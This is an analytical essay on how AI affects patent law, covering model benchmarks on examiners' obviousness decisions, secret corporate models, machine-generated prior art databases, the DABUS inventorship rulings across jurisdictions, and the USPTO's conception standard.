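Larger trials compare models with real examiners. *PANORAMA* (Lim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) collected 8,143 US patent applications from 2015 to 2024, each with the examiner's first rejection and the later notice of allowance, and tested 12 language models on three tasks. The first was to pick out, from eight documents, those the examiner had cited against a claim. The second was to find the relevant paragraph in a cited document. The third was to decide, from a claim and the cited passages, whether the examiner had rejected the claim as not new, rejected it as obvious or allowed it.

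| Task | Guessing | Best off-the-shelf model | Best small model after training on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the cited documents | 5.6 | 77.3 | 82.9 |
| Find the relevant paragraph | 27.1 | 63.3 | 70.0 |
| Judge the claim | 32.3 | 45.4 | 51.7 |

The models were much better at finding prior art than at judging what it made obvious. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest at judging obviousness, and most of the others did about as well as guessing or worse. Some gave nearly the same answer every time. GPT-4o mostly called claims obvious with one style of prompt and mostly allowed them with another.

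These scores are a poor guide to current models, because all 12 models tested date from early 2025 or before. They are also hard to interpret, because nobody has measured how well human examiners would do on the same questions. Lim and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the examiners' decisions from the original documents, then had seven patent professionals check a sample. The professionals found errors in about 7.5 percent of the claims, nearly all of them about the legal ground for rejection, which is part of what the models had to predict. The professionals also disagreed with one another on about a third of the claims, so a perfect score may be impossible.

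One small model's score on the last task rose from 15.0 to 51.7 after training on other examples. The model may have learned something about obviousness, or only how often examiners give each answer.

Newer datasets cover other parts of the job. On *PILOT-Bench* (2025), which uses decisions from the US patent office's appeal board, the best commercial models identified the legal grounds in dispute more than 75 percent of the time, against about 56 percent for the strongest open-weight model. Identifying the grounds falls far short of deciding whether the claim was obvious. *PatRe* (2026), built from 480 recent examination records, covers writing examiners' objections and applicants' replies.

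Even a model that perfectly predicted examiners' decisions would reproduce their mistakes. If examiners are too generous about inventions that AI makes easy, the model's predictions will be too.

### An experiment with dated models

A better experiment would give a model the problem that an inventor faced and count how often it produces the claimed solution, using a model whose training data ends before the application's filing date. Patent offices could do this in individual cases if they kept dated models for examiners, but testing several hundred inventions would be more informative. The sample could include patents that courts have upheld and claims that patent offices have refused, so that researchers can compare the model's hit rates with human decisions.

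As with the examiners' dated copies, someone would have to supply any prior art newer than the model's training data. The model should have no web access, and whoever writes the problem should not have read the claims. Each run should also produce a ranked list, to help separate what a skilled person would have done from what they could have done. Suppose the model lists 20 designs in each of 100 runs, and the claimed design appears in 60 lists but comes first in only three. A laboratory that can afford to test all 20 designs would probably reach the invention, while one that can afford only a single test probably would not.

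A solution that never appears is informative too, but only after enough runs. If the true chance of finding it in one run is p, the chance of missing it n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the useful approximation

p ≈ 3/n.

After 100 runs without success, one can be about 95 percent confident that the chance of success is below 3 percent per run, and after 300 that it is below 1 percent.

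To find out whether AI can help people invent things that skilled people would not invent without it, researchers would have to give the same problems to teams with and without an AI model. Patent offices are well placed to arrange this because they hold applications for 18 months before publishing them, when neither the teams nor the model could have seen the answers. With the applicants' consent, an office could run the test during that period, using an open-weight model on its own computers. It would have to exclude applicants who had already described their inventions in public.

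The same experiment could test Perritt's claim fairly. Inventors would say beforehand which of their ideas came suddenly and which came from systematic work. If models found the sudden ideas just as often as the systematic ones, the distinction would be of no use in judging obviousness. A second version could give the model only the field and its prior art, not the problem. If a solution appears often when the model is given the problem and almost never when it isn't, the inventive part was identifying the problem.

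Counting matches would still miss designs that differ from the claim but work just as well. A computer could automatically check many of those alternatives for software, but someone would have to make a drug or battery to test it.

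## How secret data and machine-written publications change what counts as obvious

An experiment like this can use only models that the patent office can obtain, and companies keep many of their best ones secret. Patent law doesn't count those secret models, because the skilled person knows only what is public. Companies with good private models can therefore invent far more easily than the hypothetical worker against whom the law judges them, which makes patents easier for them to get. Anyone with a language model can also publish millions of possible inventions. Each may become prior art against later applicants, so bulk publication may make patents harder for everyone to get.

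### Routine inside the company, surprising outside it

Ni explains how secrecy can make the obviousness test easier to pass in drug discovery. A model's performance depends heavily on its training data and settings, and drug companies rarely publish either in full. Confidential data is not prior art, so the skilled person is assumed not to have it. An examiner who compares a company's new molecule with what such a person could have found may well see an unexpected result. Ni objects that the result is unexpected because the company's tools differ from the public ones, not because the invention was difficult.

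In the earlier example of the search for a molecule that blocks an enzyme, suppose that 20 percent of the candidates from a company's private model work, but only 2 percent of those from the best public model. In 20 tests, the company has a 99 percent chance of at least one success, while a laboratory using the public model has a 33 percent chance. To reach 99 percent, the laboratory would need 228 tests and the company 21. The examiner has to ask what the laboratory would have expected. A one-in-three chance is hardly a reasonable expectation of success, so the company can patent a result that its own chemists expected.

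If the public model improves to 15 percent, the laboratory's chance rises to 96 percent, and inventions of this kind start to look obvious. Under the same legal test, a university group that relies on public tools may lose its patents, while the company can stay ahead by moving on to enzymes for which only its private model works.

Whether this is a defect depends on how many companies have such models. If only one does, nobody else would soon have found the molecule, and patent law has always rewarded inventors who are better than ordinary. But suppose ten companies each have a private model with a 20 percent hit rate. Any of them would soon have found a working molecule, yet the examiner still judges by the public model's 2 percent hit rate. The law then departs furthest from the inducement theory.

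Ni's argument is stronger for data than for skill. A secret dataset is not prior art, but the level of skill is a fact about the people who work in the field. A court could hear evidence that most laboratories succeed with one candidate in five, and it would not need to learn what is in anyone's database. A rival with an equally good model might supply such evidence to challenge the patent.

Haque and colleagues would instead let specialised, proprietary training data count in an applicant's favour. Ni replies that this would reward the large companies that already own the best data and give them another reason not to share it.

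### Evidence on the gap

Ni cites industry scientists who complain that public datasets for a given task are usually smaller than those inside large drug companies, but gives no sizes. Between 2019 and 2022, ten drug companies in a European project called MELLODDY trained models together without showing one another their data. Their combined data came to about 2.6 billion measurements on 21 million molecules. ChEMBL, a widely used public database, has about 20 million measurements on 2.4 million compounds. The average company in the project had roughly as many molecules as ChEMBL but more than ten times as many measurements.

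The gap is probably wider for clinical data. Arti Rai points out in *The Reliability Response to Patent Law's AI Challenges* (2025) that large companies own most of the trial results that could be used to build the most useful safety models, and that each company can see only its own. The FDA is developing public models that predict toxicity, which would help smaller companies and also increase what a skilled person can do. However, none of these figures measures a hit rate, and more data does not always make a model better.

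Patents themselves reveal very little about the use of AI. Rai, a law professor at Duke University, identified 40 companies that present AI as central to their drug discovery. Rai's team read the companies' American patents on molecules, treatments and other results of that work. Of the 135 patents as of December 2023, only four mentioned AI anywhere.

This does not prove that the companies hid AI's role in the other 131. Rai acknowledges that some companies may exaggerate their use of AI to investors. Conventional drug patents also disclose little about how the drugs were discovered. In 50 that Rai read, the inventors generally mentioned only which known molecules they had altered. But an examiner could not learn from the patents which tools were ordinary in drug discovery.

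The AI companies' small-molecule patents also described significantly less testing in living animals than conventional ones did. In *Patents on AI-Derived Drugs*, Freilich and Rai (2026) nevertheless see evidence of scientific progress in such patents.

### Would a duty to disclose AI use help?

Kenny Truong, whose work Ni reviews, argues that the patent office can already require applicants to disclose their use of AI. In May 2024, the office's director wrote that the office would not add such a requirement. According to Rai, several AI drug companies had objected that, under section 103, how an invention was made is irrelevant. Former directors Andrei Iancu and David Kappos argued that listing every prompt would waste everyone's time.

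Disclosure would change little for the patent under examination. An examiner who learned that a private model had found the molecule could not treat that model as prior art or hold its use against the applicant. The information would be more useful for later cases, as in Abbott's proposal, but a statement that a company used AI does not show how good the AI was. A better question would be how many candidates the applicant made and tested before one worked. The answers would quantify the gap without exposing any company's model or data.

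Large, established drug companies could evade such a duty most easily. Rai could find the 40 AI companies because they advertise their methods. A conventional company with a model in its research division does not have to advertise it, and its patent application could credit a chemist with a choice that came from the model. Other applicants might want to comply but be unable to, because, as Ni notes, drug companies increasingly rely on outside suppliers' models under contracts that forbid them to reveal the details. Anything the patent office considers material to patentability also becomes public when it grants the patent, so disclosure would most harm the companies with the most valuable secrets.

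Rai proposes rewarding applicants who disclose their use of AI instead of requiring disclosure. If an applicant described its use of AI and showed enough human involvement, the examiner would record that the application named the right inventors, and courts would treat that record as protection against later challenges. Rai thinks the description could be as short as the two-page account Insilico Medicine published of how its models contributed to rentosertib. The company's patent on the molecule contains no such account.

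This offer is more realistic than a duty that nobody can enforce. But companies whose scientists contributed a lot would gain the most from it, while those whose models did nearly everything would have reason to stay silent. The record would therefore understate what AI can do without much human help.

### Publishing inventions in bulk

The best-known attempt to block patents with machine-written text is All Prior Art, a project by the artist Alexander Reben. Its software recombines text from American patents and published applications and posts the results online. Reben hopes to "democratize ideas" and to pre-empt patent trolls, companies that acquire patents mainly to sue over them. He admits that most of the output is nonsense, but publishing costs almost nothing, so the project can post millions of ideas, a few of which may count as prior art. The project dates from 2016 or earlier, before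 today's language models. By March 2022 it had published more than 570 million texts, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2022).

A newer project, All the Patents, aims to publish every possible combination of existing patent claims. Its *About* page names Damien Riehl and Mike Bommarito as the founders. They use a language model to group the claims by meaning. Ten million claims would give about 50 trillion pairs, not counting combinations of three or more.

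Villasenor (2024), in *Ten Thousand AI Systems Typing on Keyboards*, describes how a company might do this for profit. The company would train a model on the patents and papers in its field, have the model write an enormous database of possible inventions, and put the database online. Hosting might cost about $460 a month, in Villasenor's example. American law disregards an inventor's own disclosures for a year, so the database would immediately block rivals from patenting the inventions, while the company would have twelve months to search it for anything valuable and file applications.

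The scheme has weaknesses. Publication would destroy the company's own rights in Europe, which has no comparable grace period. The company would also have to claim to have conceived inventions before any of its employees had read about them. Above all, as Villasenor points out, the scheme works only if the database is prior art.

### Whether anyone could have found the text

Putting a document online does not automatically make it prior art in the United States. In *Blue Calypso v. Groupon* (2016), Groupon challenged some patents by citing a report that a graduate student had posted on a University of Maryland web page. The Federal Circuit applied the reasonable-diligence rule for publications. Groupon could have met it by showing, for example, that a search engine had indexed the report, but it did not provide enough evidence.

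Villasenor concludes that machine-written descriptions should not count as printed publications if they have no substantive connection to human understanding. Holland & Knight sees no reason to exclude them. Since 2011 the statute has also covered anything "otherwise available to the public", so a machine-written text might count even if it is not a printed publication.

Villasenor's conclusion seems right for a database like All Prior Art, but there is a better reason for it. A skilled person with AI could search half a billion texts in seconds, but to find the one that describes a new hinge, they would have to describe the hinge in their search. Someone who knew only the problem would get thousands of results and have no reason to prefer any of them. A court could reasonably hold that a text is not accessible if only a person who already has the invention could find it.

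A rule based on human understanding would also exclude too much prior art. If an AI system posted a correct and useful algorithm, a later applicant should not be able to patent it just because nobody had read it yet. The patent scholar Dennis Crouch takes a similar view in a post on the patent office's consultation (Crouch, 2024). He is not worried about AI-written prior art as long as it advances the field, but he is concerned that a flood of senseless publications will clog the system.

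Bulk databases will probably matter more in court than at the patent office. In NPR's *Can Silly Patents Help Fight Frivolous Lawsuits* (2016), Daniel Nazer of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, doubted that Reben's project would help, since examiners tend to search narrow sources such as technical journals. But a company facing a lawsuit over a valuable patent has the money and the motive to search more widely.

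### Whether the text has to work

To destroy novelty, a text must also be enabling, meaning that a skilled person could have used it to make the invention. Under section *2121 Prior Art; General Level of Operability Required* of the USPTO's manual, American examiners presume that a publication is enabling, and the applicant must prove otherwise. This presumption made sense when technical documents took effort to write, because few people would describe in detail something that nobody could build. It makes much less sense when a program writes millions of descriptions without testing any of them.

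An applicant can easily defeat obvious gibberish. According to BlueIron IP's annotated copy of the manual, argument alone may be enough when a text appears non-enabling on its face. Modern language models write more convincing nonsense. Stanford Law School's *Patent Disclosures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment in which researchers asked AI tools how to implement unproven technologies. None of the tools produced a workable solution, but their descriptions looked credible and would often have satisfied examiners. The study used models from early 2025 or before. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be harder to spot.

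The presumption that a text enables readers to make what it describes is most powerful for chemical compounds. As Rai explains, a text can destroy a molecule's novelty by showing its structure in a long list, even if nobody has made it or knows of any use for it. A patent applicant, by contrast, must state a use. According to USPTO's *2121.02 Compounds and Compositions*, the applicant can rebut the presumption with evidence that nobody knew how to make the compound at the time, or that earlier attempts had failed. This can be awkward because the applicant must also teach how to make the molecule, and if the method is standard, the list alone was probably enabling. As AI gets better at planning chemical synthesis, more lists will be enough to enable readers to make the molecules they show.

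Rai cites estimates of between 10^33 and 10^60 possible drug-like compounds, far too many to list. Even a trillion published structures would cover at most one in 10^21 of them. A list of variants of one promising molecule is a much greater threat to patents. If chemists can vary the molecule at five positions, with 50 options at each, it has 50^5 variants, or about 312 million, which is fewer than the texts All Prior Art had published by 2022. A rival could post every variant in an afternoon and make it difficult for anyone to patent the best one. The inventor might still patent a new use for it or a new method of making it, but drug companies value those patents less.

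A description of a device that does not work can still count as prior art for obviousness. The USPTO manual quotes a 1989 decision under which such a description "is prior art for all that it teaches". The Federal Circuit applied a limit in *Raytheon v. General Electric* (2021), where the challenger relied on a NASA paper that imagined a jet engine built from advanced materials that did not yet exist. The court held that such a paper cannot make an engine obvious unless something else in the evidence would have enabled a skilled person to build it.

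A text whose instructions don't work can thus supply an idea but not the ability to carry it out. Bulk machine-written texts are poor even at supplying ideas. Someone challenging a patent as obvious usually lacks a reason to combine two known things, and a database that combines everything with everything gives no reason to try one pair over another. Machine-written publications therefore threaten novelty more than non-obviousness.

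### Protein structures and new materials

Large scientific releases are different because researchers use them. In 2022, Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute published the predicted structures of more than 200 million proteins. The database is easy to search by protein, so there is little doubt that it is accessible. The structures may give a chemist a better starting point for designing a drug, and so make some later molecules more obvious without disclosing them. The database mainly improves the tools that everybody has, which narrows the gap between public and private models.

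Predicted materials come closer to blocking patents directly. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced 2.2 million predicted crystals and released the 380,000 it judged most stable. Each entry gives a composition and an arrangement of atoms, which may be exactly what a later applicant wants to claim. An entry is enabling if a skilled person could have made the crystal, but a prediction of stability does not include instructions for making it. An applicant who had to invent a new process to make the crystal could cite others' failed attempts as evidence that the entry was not enabling, while one who used a standard method would struggle to patent it.

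### What the patent offices have said

In its 2024 consultation, the USPTO observed that the presumption of enablement does not distinguish "between who or what made the disclosure" and asked whether the presumption should apply to text that no human has reviewed (WilmerHale, *USPTO Requests Comments Regarding AI's Impact*, 2024). It also asked whether the volume of such text could become an undue barrier to patents (Baker Botts, *USPTO Seeks Public Input on the Impact of AI on Prior Art*).

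The Intellectual Property Owners Association wanted guidance for examiners on when a text is accessible and when to presume that what it describes works. Mauricio Uribe, a patent lawyer quoted in Managing Intellectual Property's *Prior art problems* (2024), doubted that a huge body of AI-written text deserved that presumption and worried about the cost of challenging it.

Europe and Japan give mass-produced text less weight. The EPO's guidelines count what a document discloses only if a skilled person could reproduce it, for inventive step as well as novelty. The Japan Patent Office's guidelines also bar examiners from citing a product that a skilled person could not have made. Both rules apply whether a person or a machine wrote the text. The Japanese office is also wary of applicants' untested predictions. In an example it published in 2019, it would refuse a claim to an adhesive whose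 properties a model had predicted but nobody had measured.

Rai would raise the American standard for all prior art by requiring a text to identify a specific and scientifically plausible use. This is better than a special rule for AI because nobody would have to prove whether a person or a machine wrote the text. But a language model can easily attach a plausible use to every molecule on a list, so the standard would also need to require some reason to believe the use is real, such as a test result or a prediction from a model whose accuracy is known.

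### Which effect is stronger in which field

Secrecy probably matters more where data is expensive to produce and a description alone is not enough to make the invention. Antibodies, catalysts and battery chemistry are likely examples. A company with years of private measurements can keep finding things that public tools miss, and a rival's list of untested ideas will rarely enable anyone to make them. Bulk publication should matter more for simple mechanical devices and consumer products, where most inventions recombine known parts and a skilled person can build from a paragraph of text. Even there, the texts will have little effect if courts require that somebody could have found them. Both effects apply to small-molecule drugs, because the best data is private but a structure is easy to publish and often easy to make.

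Patent offices could measure the effect of bulk publication from their own records by counting how often examiners cite text from such databases in each field and how often applicants overcome those citations. Court decisions would need a separate count, since the databases may come up only in litigation. Measuring the effect of secrecy would require the companies' help. A neutral laboratory could give private and public models the same unpublished targets, test the candidates and report only the hit rates. If private models did ten times better, as in the enzyme example, examiners would have good reason to distrust claims of unexpected results from the companies that own those models. If the rates were close, the secret data would matter much less than Ni fears.

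## Whether an invention made by AI can be patented

A molecule that nobody could have found with public tools may pass the obviousness test and still fail for lack of an inventor. A patent application has to name one, and nearly every country insists on a human being. There are four main views on what should happen when an AI did the inventing:

- A human must have conceived the invention. This is the law in the United States.
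- A human must have contributed significantly to the result, even if the AI did most of the work. Germany's highest civil court and a Swiss court have taken roughly this view.
- The application may name the AI, and the AI's owner gets the patent. Stephen Thaler, an American AI developer, has argued for this around the world, with Ryan Abbott as one of his lawyers.
- Nobody should get a patent, so that everyone can use the invention.

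The American rule already leaves AI-generated inventions to the public, but because of what "inventor" means in the statute rather than because anyone decided that the public should have them.

### The DABUS cases

Nearly all the case law comes from Thaler's applications. He built an AI system called DABUS (Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience). In 2018 he applied in Britain for patents on two inventions that he says DABUS made by itself. One is a food or drink container whose wall has a fractal pattern of pits and bulges, so that containers can lock together and are easier to grip and heat. The other is a light that pulses about four times a second in a fractal rhythm meant to stand out from competing signals.

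The Artificial Inventor Project, the group behind the applications, reports that both passed the British office's preliminary examination, which found them new and inventive. Thaler named DABUS as the inventor only after that. He later combined the two inventions in an international application and pursued it in 18 jurisdictions.

| Where | What happened |
|---|---|
| South Africa | The office issued a patent naming DABUS in 2021 |
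| Australia | One judge accepted DABUS in 2021; an appeal court reversed the decision in 2022 |
| United States | The Federal Circuit rejected DABUS in 2022; the Supreme Court declined the case in 2023 |
| United Kingdom | The Supreme Court rejected DABUS in 2023; the High Court rejected applications naming Thaler in 2025 |
| Germany | The Federal Court of Justice rejected DABUS but accepted Thaler in 2024 |
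| Switzerland | A federal court rejected DABUS but accepted Thaler in 2025 |
| European Patent Office | An appeal board rejected DABUS in 2021; another rejected an unclear naming of Thaler in February 2026 |
| India | The office refused the application in April 2026 |
| Japan, Taiwan, Israel, Saudi Arabia | Final refusals |
| Canada, China, South Korea, New Zealand, Brazil | Refusals, with appeals pending in March 2026 |
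| Singapore | Pending in March 2026 |

The South African patent is weak evidence that an invention made by AI can be patented, because the patent office there checks only the paperwork. The Artificial Inventor Project also lists Switzerland under granted patents, but the Swiss court only ordered the patent office to continue examining the application. The German application also went back for examination.

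India's refusal is the most recent. Intepat's *AI Inventor in India* dates it to 15 April 2026. Thaler's agent had suggested at the hearing that the AI could sign over its rights if necessary, but the Indian Patent Office (2026) answered that a machine has no rights to sign over. It also found the container obvious. An earlier German document described containers with matching curved surfaces, and two others described flanges, threads and small projections. The office reasoned that a skilled person who wanted containers to lock together would have combined these. British examiners had found the container not obvious, but their view was preliminary and came before Thaler amended the claims in India.

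The Indian decision includes a weaker argument, that the test of inventive step presupposes a human inventor because it refers to a skilled person. But the skilled person is a standard for judging obviousness, and whether a container is obvious does not depend on what produced it. The German judges reasoned this way when they held that the inventor's own thinking does not decide whether there was an inventive step.

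### When a human contribution is enough

In *DABUS* (2024), the German Federal Court of Justice considered four versions of Thaler's patent application. The first named DABUS as inventor, the second named nobody, and the third named Thaler but added to the description that DABUS had created the invention. The court rejected these three but accepted the fourth, which named Thaler as the person who had prompted DABUS to generate the invention.

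The court held that a human contribution is enough if it significantly influenced the overall success, even if it was not inventive. The judges thought that a person who had made such a contribution could always be found, because no system known to science searched for inventions without any human preparation or influence.

The ruling does not go as far as Thaler's side, which takes it to mean that a human "need only cause an invention to be made". The judges left open whether owning a system or starting its search is enough. They did not check whether Thaler had contributed enough, because the German office takes the applicant's word for it. D. Kim, a critic cited in *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions* (Shchetynin, Usta and Khan, 2026), thinks the court turned the human inventor into a legal fiction.

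The Swiss Federal Administrative Court (2025) considered more closely which person should count as the inventor. Some legal writers favour the person who assembles the data, and others the user who sets the problem. Most favour the person who recognises the AI's output as an invention. The court found this view understandable, because patent law protects results, even those discovered by accident. It doubted that paying for a system could make anyone an inventor. Thaler qualified because he had helped to supply the data and train DABUS, received its output and recognised an invention in it.

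The finding that Thaler recognised the invention is weakly supported. The court relied on the fact that he had passed the system's text to his attorneys. But he stated in his European application that DABUS itself had "identified the novelty and salience" of the container, which, if true, means he recognised little himself.

Thaler also lost the European case because of that statement. In the EPO Boards of Appeal's *Designation of inventor/DABUS* (2026), an official form named Thaler as inventor, but an addendum credited DABUS with conceiving the invention. The board refused the application because of this contradiction, not because of the use of AI. It held that an AI-generated invention can involve an inventive step and that a person who made a causal contribution to it can be the inventor, but it declined to decide how large the contribution must be. Thaler has already filed a further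 application split off from this one, as Just Patent Law (2026) reports.

The German and Swiss approach is attractive because somebody can always apply to patent an invention that is new and inventive, and patent offices need not investigate how it came about. But the approach assumes that a human always influences the result. If building an AI system and switching it on is enough influence, the requirement excludes nothing, and no court has yet said how much more the law might demand. The human influence was easy to identify in DABUS because one man had built, trained and run the system. Hundreds of people may have trained the model that a chemist uses today, and it is unclear which of them, if any, significantly influenced the chemist's molecule.

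### Naming the AI and paying its owner

Thaler could have made things easier for himself by naming himself as the inventor from the start. His side's best argument for naming DABUS is that people shouldn't have to claim they invented something a machine invented. The Artificial Inventor Project concedes that taking credit for a machine's work does the machine no injustice, but thinks it is unfair to people who do their own inventing. It also argues that patents on AI-generated inventions would encourage companies to build inventive machines, disclose the resulting inventions and bring them to market.

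The group argues that the owner should get the patent under an old rule of property law called accession, by which whoever owns a cow owns its calves and whoever owns a tree owns its fruit. The UK Supreme Court replied that the rule does not cover intangible things. The distinction is sensible, because a patent on DABUS's container would stop everyone else from making it, including someone who had thought of it independently, while a farmer who keeps a calf does not stop the neighbours from breeding their own. Owning the machine gives Thaler a good claim to its printouts, but a right to exclude others from the invention needs some other justification.

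The argument from incentives shows at most that someone should be able to get a patent. A company has the same incentive whether the patent application names the AI or an employee as the inventor. The argument also does not clearly favour giving the patent to the AI's owner. Thaler both owned and used DABUS, so his cases did not require a choice between owner and user. But if a chemist rented a model and used it to find a molecule, a rule that favoured owners would give the patent to the model's developer unless a contract said otherwise, even though the chemist's employer had paid for the search and the tests.

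### The case for leaving AI-generated inventions unpatented

If a model can design a better hinge for $200 worth of computing power, almost everything the patent earns is innovation rent, and the inducement theory gives no reason to grant the patent. Haque and colleagues argue that the public supplied much of the training data and should be free to use what the models easily produce, which supports the same conclusion. One respondent in the survey by Shchetynin and colleagues raised a separate concern, that patent trolls would use AI to generate "tons of junk patents".

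But some AI-generated inventions are expensive to develop. Suppose an AI agent needs $50 million of computing power to find a new catalyst, and rivals could analyse a sample and copy it within months. If the head start is worth $20 million, nobody will run the search without a patent. A blanket refusal treats this catalyst like the $200 hinge. If the company can use the catalyst inside its own factories, a refusal would also give it a reason to keep the catalyst secret, so the public might get neither the disclosure nor free use. In medicine, most of the cost is in the trials, as The Artificial Inventor Project points out, and data exclusivity covers only part of it.

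The argument for a ban is also strongest for inventions that would probably fail the obviousness test anyway, such as a hinge that a common model produces for $200. A ban would matter only for inventions that ordinary tools would not have reached. Some of those will have come cheaply from a private model, and a patent on them would mostly yield rent. Others will have needed a long and costly search. Whether a human had the idea is a poor way to tell the two apart, because people and machines can both produce cheap inventions and expensive ones.

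The same objection applies to the American rule. If two companies independently arrived at the same molecule, one through a chemist's idea and the other through an AI agent, only the chemist's company could patent it. Section 103 forbids examiners to count how an invention was made against the applicant when they judge obviousness, but the inventorship requirement can still rule out a patent for that reason.

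### The American standard: an idea in a human mind

In February 2024 the USPTO began assessing AI-assisted inventions with the *Pannu* factors, which courts use to decide whether someone qualifies as a joint inventor. It asked whether the human had made a significant contribution. Shchetynin and colleagues list the main principles. Posing a problem, recognising the value of the AI's output, or owning or overseeing the AI was not enough on its own. Writing a prompt designed to draw out a particular solution might be enough, as might developing an essential building block of the invention.

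The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025) withdrew all of this. Goodwin's *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) notes that the office also withdrew the worked examples. The office reasoned that an AI is not a person and so cannot be a joint inventor. The question of joint inventorship therefore does not arise when one human works with an AI, but the *Pannu* factors still apply when several humans work together.

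The ordinary test of conception remains. The inventor must have had "a specific, settled idea, a particular solution to the problem at hand". A general goal or a research plan is not enough. The inventor must also have known every feature of the claim so clearly that only ordinary skill was needed to carry it out, without extensive research or experimentation.

The guidance compares AI systems to laboratory equipment, software and databases, and treats them as tools even if they "generate ideas". The comparison fails on that point, because a microscope does not generate ideas. A chemist who reads the full structure of a molecule in a model's output has a specific, settled idea, but the guidance leaves open whether the chemist formed that idea or merely received it. If a colleague had supplied the structure, the colleague would be the inventor. Under the 2024 guidance, which the office has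 withdrawn, recognising a good output was not enough to make someone an inventor. A passage on plant patents in the current guidance points towards this strict reading, since a plant's inventor must have helped to create the plant and not only noticed that it was unusual. Courts may read the law differently, because the guidance binds only examiners.

Three versions of the search for an enzyme blocker show how the test works.

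In the first, a chemist draws a new molecule, and an AI model simulates how tightly it binds to the enzyme. The chemist is the inventor because he or she settled the structure before the model ran. The guidance takes its standard largely from *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories* (1994). In that case, a company's scientists thought of using the drug AZT against HIV, and government scientists then tested it. The Federal Circuit held that the company's scientists had conceived most of the claimed inventions before those tests, since an inventor need not know that an idea will work. The same should hold when a model does the testing, even if it eliminates nine of the chemist's ten designs.

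In the second, the chemist asks a model for molecules that block the enzyme, gets 50 suggestions, tests ten and picks the best. Before the model answered, the chemist had only a goal. On a strict reading nobody conceived the molecule, because it was complete before the chemist chose it, though on a lenient reading the chemist conceived it by choosing it. The chemist would be much safer changing the structure, say by replacing a part that breaks down too quickly, and claiming the altered molecule. Rich and Borella (2025) advise applicants to keep records of such changes along with their prompts and the AI's responses. In Switzerland the chemist would have a good chance of qualifying as the inventor without any change, at least if recognising the output is what counts.

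In the third case, an AI agent picks the enzyme, designs a molecule, has a robotic laboratory test it and reports that it works. No human has the idea until the work is finished. Thomson Reuters' *When AI drives discovery* (2026) considers a similar case, in which an AI conceived a peptide and the human team only carried out the validation that the AI directed. The patent may have no legal inventor. American law allows an owner to correct mistakes in the list of inventors, but that doesn't help if no human qualifies as one. The company might still patent something that its scientists conceived afterwards, such as a formulation that keeps the peptide stable, but rivals could sell the peptide in any other form.

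### Why a more capable skilled person cuts both ways

Conception is complete when only ordinary skill is needed to carry the idea out. If ordinary skill now includes using AI, a person can complete conception earlier.

Suppose a biologist discovers that blocking a certain enzyme stops a disease, and claims treatment with any molecule that blocks it, but does not yet have such a molecule. If only 1 percent of the candidate molecules tested block the enzyme, a court could well conclude that extensive research still lay ahead and that the biologist had only a research plan. If a widely used AI model raises the rate to 20 percent, the remaining work begins to look routine, so the biologist may have conceived the treatment before anyone used the model. The AI's part in finding the molecule would then not threaten the biologist's status as inventor.

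The same hit rate counts against the biologist on obviousness, because the patent now depends entirely on whether the choice of enzyme was obvious.

The tests for obviousness and conception don't contradict each other. Obviousness depends on how hard it was to get from the prior art to the invention, while conception depends on how hard it was to get from the inventor's idea to a working result. Applicants need the first step to be difficult and the second to be easy, but better AI tends to make both easier. They can hardly argue that the skilled person had a model for one step but not the other. If an inventor testifies that the model made the remaining work routine, a challenger can quote that testimony to argue that the invention was obvious. Kubin and Goodwin's description of their own cloning steps as standard was used against them in this way.

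The effect is much weaker for a claim to one particular molecule. The inventor must have known every feature of the claim, including the structure, and ordinary skill cannot supply that structure to someone who has only the idea of "something that blocks this enzyme". A better-equipped skilled person therefore mainly helps those who claim an invention by what it does, and such claims are also the most at risk of being found obvious.

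### How 23 people judged six inventions

Shchetynin and colleagues tested how people apply such standards. They published their study in May 2026 but conducted the survey in August 2024, before the current American guidance. They asked 23 people whether the human in each of six cases met "the legal criteria to be named as the inventor". Eleven were experienced in patent law and four were experts in AI. Many of the others were students or had only a basic knowledge of either field.

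In the first case, a researcher asked ChatGPT to write patent claims for a bicycle that folds as compactly as possible. In the second, the researcher also asked for a single frame with a folding fork and a folding rear section. The next two cases concerned an air purifier. The researcher chose which parts to vary and over what range, and an AI simulation found the best combination. In the second version, the researcher also noticed that a design with one fan instead of two worked almost as well and used less energy. The last two cases started from an Apple patent on touchscreen gestures. The researcher asked ChatGPT to improve it without infringing it and then to edit it.

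| Case | Not an inventor | Neutral | Inventor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle, one general prompt | 70% | 13% | 17% |
| Bicycle, with specific changes | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| Air purifier, AI finds the best settings | 13% | 22% | 65% |
| Air purifier, human picks a simpler design | 13% | 22% | 65% |
| Touchscreen, one general prompt | 44% | 22% | 35% |
| Touchscreen, with edits | 39% | 17% | 44% |

With so few respondents, each person counts for more than four percentage points. The researcher's extra prompts for the bicycle raised the number who accepted the human as inventor from four to seven. The contrast between the air purifier and the first bicycle is large enough to take seriously, but most of the other differences are too small.

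In their comments, patent experts disagreed about how much the human had contributed. For the revised bicycle, one thought the user had supplied the solution and the AI had only added obvious details, while another thought the user had specified little and the AI had added new features nobody requested. For the first touchscreen case, one expert credited the human with the "inventive spark" and another saw no human contribution.

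The broad support for the air-purifier researcher is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of conception. The researcher set a range of 0 to 100 millimetres for one gap, and the simulation found that 4 millimetres was best, a figure nobody had in mind beforehand. Respondents seem to have asked whether the human contributed something important, which is closer to the German test. But the question did not specify which country's law to apply, so people may have disagreed about the law as well as the facts. One patent expert accepted the researcher as inventor but doubted that the purifier deserved a patent, because if the AI could optimise the settings, a skilled person might have found them obvious. Respondents had been told, however, to assume the inventions were not obvious.

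### Whether it pays to keep quiet

An applicant who names a human inventor and doesn't mention AI will rarely have trouble at the patent office. The USPTO presumes that the people named are the true inventors, and neither the EPO nor the German office checks whether they are. Thaler told the EPO that the inventor was his AI system, DABUS, and he lost. During the appeal he filed a form that named himself and didn't mention DABUS. The EPO Boards of Appeal accepted that this might on its face solve the problem, but refused to consider the form because he could have filed it years earlier. Examiners had twice invited him to make a new request, and he had declined.

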